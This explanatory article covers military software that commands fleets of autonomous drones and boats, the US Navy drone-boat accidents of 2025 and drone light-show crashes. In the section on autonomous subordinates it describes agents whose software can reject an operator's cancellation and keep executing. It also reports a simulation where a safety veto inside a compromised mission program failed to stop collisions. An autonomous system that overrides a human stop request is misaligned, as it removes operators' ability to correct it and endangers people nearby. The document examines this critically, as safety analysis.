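# Autonomous software in command of other autonomous vehicles: testing, failure and accountability

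## How one layer of software comes to control many autonomous vehicles

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. For a long time, a person steered each one by radio or loaded a fixed route into it before it set off. Most newer ones can keep themselves stable and hold a course without help, and armed forces and their suppliers are now adding a layer of mission software. This software decides what one or more vehicles should do to carry out a task and sends them the orders. The vehicles run their own automated control software, so one automated system commands others while a person supervises. The defence industry calls this field "mission autonomy".

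It took time for people to distinguish software that controls many vehicles from software that makes a single vehicle autonomous. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (2020), an article from the American arms maker Lockheed Martin, repeated a 2012 complaint by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that people looked for autonomy only at the scale of the single vehicle. By 2024 another American company, Anduril, could show journalists four small jet drones flying a defensive patrol together over Texas. When the operator sent one of them after a simulated enemy fighter, the other three adjusted their paths to fill the gap. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* noted that the demonstration was tightly scripted. When asked what would happen if the drones lost contact with one another, or if the enemy shot down the interceptor, Anduril said it would need to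 develop software for every such case.

### The layers, from the bottom up

The lowest layer is the vehicle control software, which keeps one vehicle stable, steers it and runs its basic safety functions. One example is PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones and small ground vehicles. *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, a page in PX4's public manual, describes how another program can take control, usually from a second computer aboard the same vehicle. That program can specify a position, speed or tilt angle, or set the power of each motor directly. The closer a command is to the motors, the less of PX4's own control stays in force, and direct motor commands bypass its control loops entirely.

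PX4 requires a "proof of life" signal from the outside program twice a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, PX4 leaves this mode and lands, or takes another action the owner has configured. Engineers call this response fail-safe, meaning that the vehicle enters a state they assume to be harmless, although landing is more dangerous over a harbour than over a field. But the signal proves very little. When the outside program uses ROS 2, a common robotics toolkit, the proof of life travels separately from the orders, so PX4 will not react if new orders stop coming while the proof of life continues.

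Mission software sits above this. It handles routes, sectors and targets, while the layer below does most of the balancing and steering. The Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a US Navy standard for uncrewed boats and submarines, illustrates what passes between the two layers. The examples in Wilhelm (2023), *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, include commands to follow waypoints, hover, drift, keep station or work the anchor, and reports on fuel, battery, engine, position and speed. The standard also has a service for the bell, whistle and gong. The US Air Force has its own interface standard for uncrewed combat aircraft.

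Some systems add an orchestrator, a top layer that turns a person's stated intent into tasks for a mixed fleet. The Pentagon has run a competition to find one. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the orchestrator's job as merging intelligence feeds into one picture, keeping aircraft out of each other's way, assigning tasks and tracking whose drone is where. Ukraine's Delta software, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, is the common layer for a force with around 400 types of drone. CSIS expects this layer eventually to make decisions by itself across the whole sequence from detection to strike.

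A product can span more than one of these layers. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) classes Anduril's Lattice as mission software, while CSIS lists it as an orchestration system, and it does some of both. The human operator is above all the layers and states the task, watches its progress, approves certain steps and may try to cancel it.

### One order on its way down and back

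When an operator orders drones to search an area, the order passes from the operator through each layer of software to the drones' motors and payload. This path is the delegation chain, and Anduril's manuals for outside developers describe much of it in detail.

Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, a guide for companies that connect vehicles to Lattice, requires a vehicle to publish its position, its condition and a catalogue of the tasks it can perform before it receives any orders. In the guide, an "agent" is the recipient of a task and can be one vehicle or a whole group, so a person can give an order without seeing how many vehicles it goes to. The operator picks an agent and a task, marks the location and presses a button. Lattice then sends the task with a description, a recipient and an author. According to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, the author can be a person or another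 system, so an order can also originate with software.

Mission software then splits the area into sectors, gives each vehicle one, and turns each sector into a string of waypoints. The vehicle control software converts each waypoint into headings and speeds, then into settings for motors and control surfaces. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, a drone operator at a 2026 trial on Salisbury Plain in England, described much the same sequence in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). He said the drones fly to a location, the software breaks down the sector, and the drones scan it and send back images.

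Agents report progress to Lattice through a fixed set of statuses. Lattice marks the task as sent. The agent then reports that its machine has received the task, that it acknowledges the task, that it will comply, that it is executing, and finally that it is done, successfully or otherwise. Every status after "sent" comes from the agent, and some mean less than they seem to. Anduril's sample program reports "executing" as soon as the task arrives, and "done" can mean only that the objective has been met according to the agent's own logic.

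Lattice does not wait for an agent to confirm receipt, and the guide warns that a dropped connection might cause an agent to skip a task without anyone noticing. To guard against this, Lattice can send regular heartbeat messages, and an agent that stops receiving them should reconnect. One of Anduril's two interfaces sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds by default, but on the other the developer has to turn it on.

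Each layer therefore has only part of the information. The vehicle control software has precise data on the vehicle's tilt, speed and battery, but the waypoints it receives don't indicate that a search is under way or that a waypoint is badly chosen. The mission software holds the search plan and each vehicle's reported position, but may have no data on why one has slowed down. At a higher level still, Anduril's sample code reduces a vehicle's condition to "online" and "healthy", in a report that expires after one minute. A person could hardly supervise a large group without this kind of simplification, but it also means that a problem can start in the lower layers well before any sign of it reaches the top.

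### Central, hierarchical and distributed coordination

The commands described so far pass from one level down to the next, but vehicles can also make decisions among themselves. Under central coordination, one entity makes all the decisions for the group. It may be a ground station or a leader drone, according to *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026), a survey of drone networks. Distributed coordination leaves decisions to the individual vehicles. Hierarchical coordination keeps some central planning but spreads execution over lower levels, which scales better and responds faster than central coordination. In a search, a central planner would assign every sector itself. A hierarchical planner would give each of three lead drones a third of the area to divide further. In a distributed group, the drones would agree on the division by exchanging messages.

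Real designs mix onboard autonomy with central control. *A Modular and Scalable System Architecture for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (2025) describes a research design built on PX4. Each drone has a companion computer for autonomous work, and a ground station can take central control when autonomous operation is not feasible.

Sources define "swarm" differently. Lockheed Martin's article reserved the word for groups that have no individual plans and typically decide by consensus. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, applies it to any collection of software and hardware that lets one operator control several platforms. A usable middle meaning is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another rather than each being steered by a person. The type of coordination also matters after an accident, because a consensus may leave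 only scattered messages instead of the single record of a decision that a central planner leaves.

### Why buyers want one program for many vehicles

Jamming is the most pressing reason to put control software aboard the vehicle. A drone that depends on a continuous link to its pilot tends to fall or drift off course when an enemy cuts the link, and according to CSIS, so do most uncrewed systems now in use. Software aboard the vehicle can keep controlling it without the link. In September 2025, the US Navy flew a Kratos BQM-177A target drone using Hivemind, mission software from the American company Shield AI. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes the software as offering flight without GPS where communication between pilot and drone is compromised.

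According to CSIS, a small strike drone in Ukraine has a crew of three to six: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to strike. A force that loses thousands of drones can buy replacements more easily than it can train more crews.

Buyers also want to be able to change supplier. The Navy slides describe needing a separate solution for every combination of vehicle, mission, payload and control station, and propose common interfaces so that programmes can reuse software and buy the best component from any maker. They also warn that the standard is "NOT" plug and play, and that full interoperability takes further engineering work. CSIS complains that manufacturers still ship orchestration software that works only for their own drones, and names Lattice as an example. Anduril, however, presents Lattice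 for Mission Autonomy as a way to coordinate government-owned and third-party vehicles too. Even if Lattice works as intended, a navy that can change boat builders could still become dependent on its software supplier, which is one reason CSIS wants the military to own the orchestration layer.

Reuse may also save time. Shield AI and the avionics maker Honeywell say that Hivemind cut the work before a first autonomous flight from an estimated 54 weeks to six (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). The 54 weeks is the companies' own estimate of how long the work would have taken without Hivemind. After the six weeks, one multirotor could fly autonomously, and Honeywell's team spent a further three months on its model for detecting and tracking targets.

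Several demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 showed this kind of control. On 29 July 2026 Shield AI and the Taiwanese manufacturer Thunder Tiger sent two drone boats, a SeaShark 600 and a larger SeaShark 800, to search part of Dapeng Bay in southern Taiwan. The Hivemind software took the mission parameters and assigned each boat a sector, according to Focus Taiwan's *Thunder Tiger, Shield AI demonstrate mission autonomy software* (2026). When one boat detected a vessel of interest, it shared the contact with the other. The first boat chased the vessel while the second approached by a route the software had optimised, and together they "expelled" it. Staff from Taiwan's coast guard and its state weapons developer attended.

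In the makers' own announcement, Shield AI (2026) adds that the boats used radar, images and the identification signals that ships broadcast, and that Hivemind had never before run a team of vehicles on water. It says that larger teams and operation in the open ocean are still to come. Neither account reports how many attempts were made or whether anyone had to step in. A Shield AI representative also said that five boats could cover up to 8.3 times their combined search area if Hivemind chose the routes, but this is a forecast, and the fleet in the bay had only two boats. Both came from one manufacturer, so the event is better evidence that Hivemind can coordinate boats than that it can run on any vehicle.

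A demonstration in Munich in December 2025 went further on that second point. The software company Auterion ran ten drones from three manufacturers under its Nemyx program, eight of them small attack drones and two fixed-wing scouts. Auterion (2025) described the formation, which it showed to government customers, as a single combat entity guided by human operators. The details in Rozouvan's article, *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, come from the company or its chief executive, who left two of the three manufacturers unnamed. The "hundreds" in the title refers to the number of drones the design should support, while the largest group the article reports is about 20.

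In September 2026, the US Navy reported a test at a range in California. Human planners set the roles, timing, authorities and limits for a mission, and a new program translated their plan into instructions that an MQ-20 Avenger drone carried out. AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the Navy intends the program to work across different aircraft and mission software, though this test involved one aircraft. Together, these events show that the arrangement can work under favorable conditions, in front of guests, with groups of up to about 20 vehicles, but they give almost no information on how often it fails.

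### When the thing under command is itself autonomous

A motor does what its controller commands, within physical limits. An autonomous vehicle is a less predictable subordinate.

Under Anduril's guide, an agent should check whether it can perform a task and reject the task if it cannot. Once the agent has the task, an operator can only request its cancellation. Lattice passes the request to the agent, and the agent's software accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the operator's screen shows the task still executing, with a note that it is already active and cannot be cancelled. Under an older Anduril page, *Lifecycle*, the agent was to stop at once. There can be good reasons for the change, since an aircraft halfway through a landing should probably finish it. Anduril offers the code as a demonstration, and a fielded vehicle may have other means of stopping.

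The receiving vehicle may also reinterpret or delay an order. If an outside program signals to the PX4 autopilot that it will control a multicopter's speed but leaves a position in the message, the drone flies to that position. A fixed-wing aircraft that receives a position without a code for the type of manoeuvre flies in a flower-like pattern. A mission program that controls several types of vehicle has to follow the correct conventions for each type. In Anduril's scheme, "will comply" and "executing" are separate reports, and an unknown time can pass between them.

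Some of the vehicle's state is hidden from the layer above. For example, if a drone's companion computer crashes, the drone may already be landing under PX4's fail-safe while the mission software still counts its sector as covered.

The two layers may also conflict when both respond to the same hazard, even if either response would work alone. If a ship appears ahead, for example, the mission software may plot a course to the left of it while the vehicle's own collision avoidance turns right. PX4's manual warns of a similar problem inside the autopilot. The autopilot cannot distinguish external ROS 2 messages from its own internal ones, and two controllers that write to the same channel can cause "unexpected, and possibly catastrophic, behaviour".

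One answer is to decide in advance which layer has final authority. Borghoff and colleagues simulated two drones and a ground vehicle, each with a safety monitor that could veto any command. The distance at which the veto took effect had to suit the vehicle. A drone approaching at 5 metres per second travelled about 4 metres past that point before stopping, so the team set the drones' limit at 10 metres instead of the default 1.5. Which component enforced the veto mattered even more. The veto prevented no collisions when the researchers relied on the program it was meant to restrain and then compromised that program. An independent gate prevented every collision that a forged mission or a compromised program would otherwise have caused. The team adds that public descriptions of the leading military systems, including those of Anduril and Auterion, contain little evidence of a physically independent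 veto, though companies may have safeguards that they do not publish.

A group of vehicles can fail in ways that a single vehicle cannot. In a common-cause failure, several vehicles fail at once from one shared source. For example, twenty drones receive the same wrong altitude setting in an update and all fly into the same hill. Common mission software makes this kind of failure more likely because any defect in it is present on every vehicle. In a cascading failure, trouble in one vehicle makes others fail in turn. For example, when a drone drops out, its neighbours take over its sector, and the extra flying drains their batteries until they drop out too. In a group-level violation, the vehicles' combined actions break a mission rule even though each vehicle's own actions are permitted. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos,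 Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vehicles that each stay under their own limit on radio transmission while the group exceeds the mission's limit.

### Testing, assurance and human oversight

Discussions of these systems often conflate three things that can succeed or fail separately. One is testing, which means running the system, in simulation or outdoors, and recording what it does. Groups are hard to test because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Ten vehicles, each in one of the seven task states in Anduril's guide, can be in 7¹⁰ combinations, about 282 million, without counting changes in weather or lost communication links. Many of those combinations are equivalent for practical purposes, but testers have to show which ones are.

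Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are usually only part of it. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that nobody can exhaustively predict the behaviour of AI-based mission software. They therefore propose that programmes write down what the system must never do and enforce those limits in a separate component that stays fixed while the mission software changes. They based the proposal on a review of literature and policy, and did not build or test the component.

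Human oversight is a person's ability to understand what the system is doing and to approve, change or stop it in time. It is separate from testing, since an operator may be unable to intervene in well-tested software and may have a stop button for untested software. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 required a related quality, "controllability", in military AI systems as well as in the munitions they direct. CSIS defines it as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. One approval can also cover more than one order. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, every mission needed a person's authorisation to start, but the authorisation stayed valid for 15 seconds. During that time, the software could issue the mission again for the same target as long as its sensors kept confirming the threat.

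## Three drone boat failures in US Navy tests in 2025

Between May and July 2025, US Navy tests of small drone boats went wrong three times. In May, more than a dozen boats rejected commands and stopped. In June, a boat that should have been inert drove off while tied to a towboat, capsizing the towboat. In July, one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. Nobody died. The evidence is uneven. The Navy investigated the June accident, and some of its findings are public. The evidence for May is an internal report with comments by four sailors and an acknowledgement from the supplier. There is little evidence for July beyond a video and anonymous accounts.

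The tests took place in the last months of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023 to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. David Jeans of Reuters (2025) put its cost at $1 billion, and its deadline was August 2025. Its boats included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot vessel that the American company BlackSea Technologies was producing by the dozen each month. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris had each written an autonomous operating system for the GARC, so two boats that looked the same could run different companies' software.

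### May: the boats that stopped

Shelby Holliday and colleagues (2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*'s *'We Do Fail … a Lot'*, described an exercise in which the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them "dead" in the water. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, a summary of the same reporting, says over a dozen boats idled. The stalled boats were a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and military crews worked through the night and until nine the next morning to tow them in.

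Under Anduril's guide, an agent should refuse a task it cannot perform, so a refusal is not strange in itself. In May, Lattice may have rejected what the operators sent, or the boats' own control software may have rejected what Lattice sent. Either way, the fallback was to idle and wait, which makes sense only if a waiting boat is safe.

Idling the engine is a safe fallback on a test bench, but at sea an idling boat drifts with the wind and current and can't get out of anyone's way. A support vessel can tow one idle boat home. When more than a dozen idle at once, they have to wait for a support vessel to be free, which is presumably why the towing took all night.

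The boats probably failed together because of a common cause. The sailors who reported on the exercise asked for a correction to the software configuration, which suggests a problem with one shared setting rather than a dozen separate breakdowns. Anduril's later description of a single software fault is consistent with this.

People on the scene could easily see that the boats had stopped, but knowing this helped them little. The boats were towed through the night, which suggests that nobody could drive them home by remote control, or that nobody thought it safe to try.

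In an otherwise routine follow-up report, four sailors made unusually strong comments. They warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the contractor. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the configuration immediately. Holliday and colleagues reported that the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

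These two positions are compatible, because nobody was hurt in May and the sailors were writing about what could happen next time. Their comments carry some weight because they wrote them for an internal report rather than the press. But they were not running an inquiry, and the quoted words do not show what the company's representatives told the Navy or what was wrong with it.

### June: a boat under tow

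The second accident happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, inside Channel Islands Harbor Marina in southern California, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Manson gives the fullest account of the sequence of events.

Support vessels were towing GARCs out to sea for a test of both companies' software. The drone boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. Nobody was to enable the autonomy software until the boats were a good distance from shore, and a safety lock was meant to stop it from starting early. Then an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of the boats with L3Harris software a message that disabled the lock.

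The drone boat went into autonomy mode, which required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, and the nearest object was the vessel towing it. It sped off with the line still attached, alternately speeding up and slowing down, and began to swing in a half-circle across the front of the towboat. The towboat capsized and its captain went into the water. The drone boat, still on the line, then turned round and came back fast towards the overturned towboat. The captain of a second towboat drove his vessel between them, and a third towboat picked up the man in the water about three minutes after the drone boat first moved.

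The Navy's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that emergency responders had recovered the captain, but according to Manson, the third towboat did. He escaped serious harm according to both accounts, and he declined medical attention.

An 80-metre separation rule is sensible on open water, because a boat moving at 30 knots, a plausible speed for a fast craft, covers that distance in about five seconds. A boat under tow, however, cannot obey the rule if the tow line is shorter than 80 metres. The accounts do not give the length of the line, but a small towboat in a marina would hardly use one that long.

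How software responds to a rule it can't satisfy depends on its design. If it responds by trying to move the drone boat away from the towboat, it will keep applying power. The line then goes tight and the drone boat can only move in an arc around the towboat, which is close to the path Manson describes. A tight line pulling from the side can roll a small vessel over, which tug crews call girting. This explanation is an inference from the reported movements, and accounts of the incident differ. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says the drone boat hit the towboat, whereas Manson and the Navy's statement mention no impact before the capsize.

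If the inference is right, the rule worked as written, but the system had no record of the tow. Judging by the boat's behaviour, its autonomy software had data on a nearby obstacle but nothing to identify it as the towboat. The vehicle control software turned the resulting orders into thrust and steering, as it would for a boat that wasn't under tow. The operator on the dock had a link to the boat and evidently no safeguard against sending it the wrong message. The towboat's captain knew about the tow but, Manson writes, had no way to take control.

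Towing was also routine in these tests. More than a dozen boats were towed back in May, and boats were towed out of the harbour in June. A towing mode that kept the engine in neutral and rejected every request for autonomy would have been a small addition to the software.

Manson says it remains unclear why the boat then charged at the capsized towboat, when it should have stayed 80 metres from every object. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the line dragged the bow round or that the towboat sat too low in the water for the sensors to detect it.

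Engineers call it mode confusion when a person acts on a wrong belief about what mode a machine is in. The classic examples come from airliner cockpits, where a pilot expects one response from the autopilot and gets another. In June the people in the harbour expected the drone boat to follow passively under tow. There was also a mismatch between parts of the machine. The autonomy software's rules suited a boat already at sea, and the lock kept those rules from applying earlier. Once the lock was off, either the software had no separate check on whether the boat was in a harbour, or that check failed.

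#### What the investigators found

In the first official explanation, given within days, a spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. According to Manson, a safety investigation soon traced it to the operator on the dock, who had made what she calls a "fat-finger mistake".

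This doesn't explain why the autonomy mode started once the lock was removed. Manson writes only that it "had somehow turned on". The boat's software may have been set to enter autonomy as soon as the lock came off, or a second command may have been waiting. If either is true, the operator's slip explains only the removal of the lock, and the rest of the accident was due to the design.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That would fill the gap, and the boundary between these layers is where one would expect trouble. But this is one anonymous person's summary of two different accidents, and the findings that the Navy and Manson have reported do not go that far.

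### July: a collision with a stalled boat

The Pentagon designed the July test, also off California, to show off its best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and checked them with two sources and against images of the terrain and the marking GARC-096 on one of the boats.

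According to The Maritime Executive, the clip shows a grey boat adrift. A black boat approaches it from starboard at high speed, hits a wave, leaves the water, rides over the grey boat's foredeck and appears to continue on its course. Reuters reported that the two boats were made by Saronic and BlackSea but did not say which had hit the other. The Maritime Executive judged from the boats' appearance that the drifting one was a Saronic Corsair and the other a BlackSea GARC.

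No inquiry into this collision has published a finding, and the Navy and both makers declined to comment to Reuters. It is not clear whether one mission program directed both boats. The moving boat may have kept going because its sensors missed the stalled boat or detected it too late, or because its software gave priority to the planned route. If one program did direct both boats, it may have kept them apart by scheduling where each should be and when, and the stall would have disrupted that schedule without any new order being sent.

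The people present had the missing information, because they could see that a boat had stopped and were trying to restart it. The GARC can run under remote control as well as autonomously, so in principle someone could have steered the moving boat away or cut its engine, but none of the accounts reports that anyone tried. Trying would have made no difference in the last moments, because the boat had left the water and could not steer.

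### Why stopping was not safe

In May the boats idled because their software was designed to do so when something went wrong, while the July stop seems to have been the fault itself. In both cases, nearby vessels faced the same hazard of a boat that would not move out of their way.

A fail-safe stop therefore depends on other boats noticing the stopped boat and going around it, and on somebody fetching it before it drifts into something. Crewed ships can rely on human lookouts to help them spot and avoid a stopped boat, but designers have to build that ability into drone boats. A stopped boat could broadcast that it has stopped, and the mission software could close off the water around it. The other boats could treat any boat that falls silent as an obstacle near its last known position, with a margin that grows the longer the silence lasts.

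A rule that every boat stops whenever one does might have prevented the July collision, but it would also have deliberately repeated the problem seen in May, when one boat's failure became a failure of many. The whole group would be adrift, with no boat able to move aside. The alternative is a fail-operational design, which can carry on safely after a fault. A drone boat might leave the exercise slowly on a simple backup program and hold position in an agreed area. This design costs more and works only if the engine and the backup program survive the fault.

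The Navy had another mass stop in August, when a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, halted a test off California, according to the Reuters article *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The article, which draws on internal Navy documents, reports that two dozen drone boats were left bobbing for almost an hour while their operators could not connect to them. Neither the boats nor their autonomy software appears to have caused the stop. Onboard mission software is meant to keep a vehicle going when the link fails, but these boats did not continue. The software may not have been ready for that, or the test rules may have required constant contact with a person, which would have been a reasonable precaution after June.

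### Replies and repairs

L3Harris responded to the June findings by pointing out that the operator who sent the message did not work for the company. Its spokesperson told Manson that the software had "demonstrated its ability to control a mix of uncrewed platforms", including those from different manufacturers. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomous software products, told Jeans that the company stands behind the product's safety and integrity. Who employed the operator matters for legal responsibility, among other things, but the response is weak as an engineering answer. Any operator, whoever employs them, will eventually press the wrong key, and a single message should not be able to make a towed boat drive off.

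After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by Jeans. L3Harris and the unit declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not respond. The timing suggests that the accidents were related to the pause, but no official has given a reason, and Jeans does not report that either boat in the July collision carried L3Harris software.

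Anduril replied to the press coverage in November 2025 with an essay, *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company conceded "we do fail … a lot" and accused reporters of picking out a handful of setbacks from the thousands of tests it runs each year. It acknowledged that several boats had needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It added that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface.

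That last remark is probably a fair description of what went wrong, and Anduril is right that it is better to find such problems in a test than in a war. Its appeal to thousands of tests is less convincing, because most of them presumably involve one aircraft or one component on a company site. The May failure should be weighed against the number of times Anduril had launched a large group of boats together, which is probably much smaller. The reply also fails to answer the sailors' main complaint. They objected to the safety violations and to the guidance the company had given them, and a software fix addresses neither. Defense Tech Signals' newsletter *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, whose author writes as someone who has served in the military, makes a related criticism. It accepts that test failures are normal but objects to a company selling its products as ready for battle and then, when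 they fail, describing them as still in development.

All the publicly known fixes to the drone boats concern the June accident. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety stand-down, in which everyone involved halts work to review procedures, and said it was adding new procedures. Manson reports that the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons, which matters because their programs run on identical hulls in the same harbour.

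The button is the better of the two changes to the boats. A single message from the dock could release the old lock, but a switch on the boat does not depend on the radio link or the software that handles messages. In this respect it resembles the independent gate that worked in the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues. The display gives a towboat captain who can read "autonomous" on the boat behind him a chance to cut the line, although in June he would have had very little time.

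Neither change lets the software detect that the boat is on a tow line. A boat could still break down after its crew has pressed the button and run a test at sea, and need a tow home as the boats did in May. Unless someone resets the button, the boat will be towed with its autonomy available and its 80-metre rule in force. The button also can't help a captain who is already in the water. The accounts mention no new way for a towboat to stop the boat it is towing.

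### The programmes since then

By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Manson adds that the people running it were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, or ready to send one into a situation where it would have to coordinate with other vehicles or carry out a specific attack plan. The program was therefore far short of the self-directing swarms that military leaders had said they needed to deter China around Taiwan.

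In August 2025, four people told Jeans that the Navy office in charge of buying drone boats, which also promotes the common interface standard, was under review after a series of setbacks and might be restructured or closed. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, over a complaint that the Naval Inspector General had substantiated. The reports do not connect his dismissal to the accidents. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's progress with robotic and autonomous systems. It concluded that the Navy must improve how it develops them, according to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026).

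Drone boat purchases have continued. In August 2026 the American shipbuilder HII announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had recognised the successful completion of its prototype project for a small, inexpensive drone boat. The boat runs HII's own autonomy software, according to the company's statement in Seapower Magazine's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026). ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with Kraken Technology Group* (2026) reports that Anduril has partnered with the boat builder Kraken to offer the Navy small drone boats. The Navy cancelled the programme for which Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai were designing a larger vessel, and then left Anduril off its new list of warships, according to GeekWire's *Anduril exits Seattle shipyard following canceled Navy program*.

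Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the two companies had gone ahead with a demonstration anyway. Lattice and HD Hyundai's navigation software ran together for about three and a half hours on a 368-ton former Navy support vessel near Long Beach, California. As on the small boats, one company's program handled the mission and another's handled the ship. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, citing the companies' statement, reports that the trial included changes of mission, coordination between several vessels and emergency responses to system failures, while control stations on shore watched in real time. If the staged failures included a disagreement between the two programs, the trial directly tested the boundary between them, where Jeans's source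 said the 2025 accidents originated. In the same month, the Navy confirmed that a carrier strike group had sailed with a midsize uncrewed vessel for the first time.

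## Drone light show accidents in Melbourne and Orlando

The US Navy has published little about its drone boat accidents. Drone light shows are among the few large fleets of uncrewed vehicles whose accidents civil investigators have examined in public. Two shows of 500 drones each went wrong because of problems that affected the whole fleet. In Melbourne in July 2023, the wind was too strong for the drones and 427 ended up in the harbour. In Orlando in December 2024, the pilot had put the show in the wrong position. Drones collided, and one hit a seven-year-old boy.

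Light-show drones make very few decisions. Designers plan every path in advance, and each drone follows its own list of timed positions and light colours. The drones don't divide up work or change the plan between them, although investigators call the fleets swarms. The accidents are therefore evidence about settings and conditions that a whole fleet shares, and about how well one or two people can supervise hundreds of machines, but not about how software that plans or learns will behave.

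### Melbourne, July 2023

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025) describes how a laptop running software from the Chinese manufacturer Damoda sent the plan to the drones over Wi-Fi and then monitored them. Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors to avoid a collision, so safety depended on each one being in the right place at the right time. The pilot could order one drone or all of them to hold position, return or land, and had a hand controller as a backup.

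The drones' wind limit was 8 metres per second. After earlier gusts above that limit, the crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground 13 minutes before launch. The pilot said the wind would probably be stronger at show height, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. The last checklist item was the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified". The crew launched without measuring the wind again.

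The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15, and after a ten-second countdown the drones rose in ten layers of 50. Within 15 seconds of the first lift-off, 45 drones were out of position. Half a minute later, 123 were, about a quarter of the fleet. By then the copilot had called out more than 50 errors, and the pilot had warned people nearby that drones might fall on them. At 18:31:11 the fleet set off over the water because that was the next step in the plan and nobody had to confirm it.

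The wind then rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower layers. At 18:31:43, a minute after the copilot's count, the pilot tried to make the fleet hold position, but had not selected any drones to receive the command. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected.

By then, most of the drones could not hold position. Damoda's analysis of the flight logs found motors at full power and drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees. They couldn't resist the wind and stay up at the same time, so they sank slowly into the harbour. The laptop lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. Most were still listed as holding position when it did, because the label showed the last command rather than what the drones were doing.

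#### The wind reading in the corner

Damoda's software calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt, motor speed and drift, and displayed the highest value in the top right corner of the laptop screen throughout the flight. The reading reached the limit within seconds of launch, but neither pilot knew the display existed. Damoda had added it in a new software version, which the operator, the Australian Traffic Network, received in April 2023 and introduced without formal training. At least one of the company's other pilots knew about it.

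The software also had no alert for wind above the limit. Damoda said the crew should have been watching the wind reading. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau recommended an alert, noting that airliners have stall warnings even though their pilots already have an airspeed indicator. It did not call the missing alert a cause, because it could not establish that the crew would have learned from an alert both that the reading existed and what it meant.

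The software also reported position errors, but it presented them drone by drone. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position produced a "T" error, which the software classed as something to monitor. That is reasonable for one drone, but when dozens report the same minor error within seconds, the most likely cause is something affecting all of them. The software had pop-up warnings for other problems involving many drones, such as a failed upload. A similar warning for a sudden rise in position errors would have been useful even to a crew that had never noticed the wind reading.

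#### Protections built for one drone at a time

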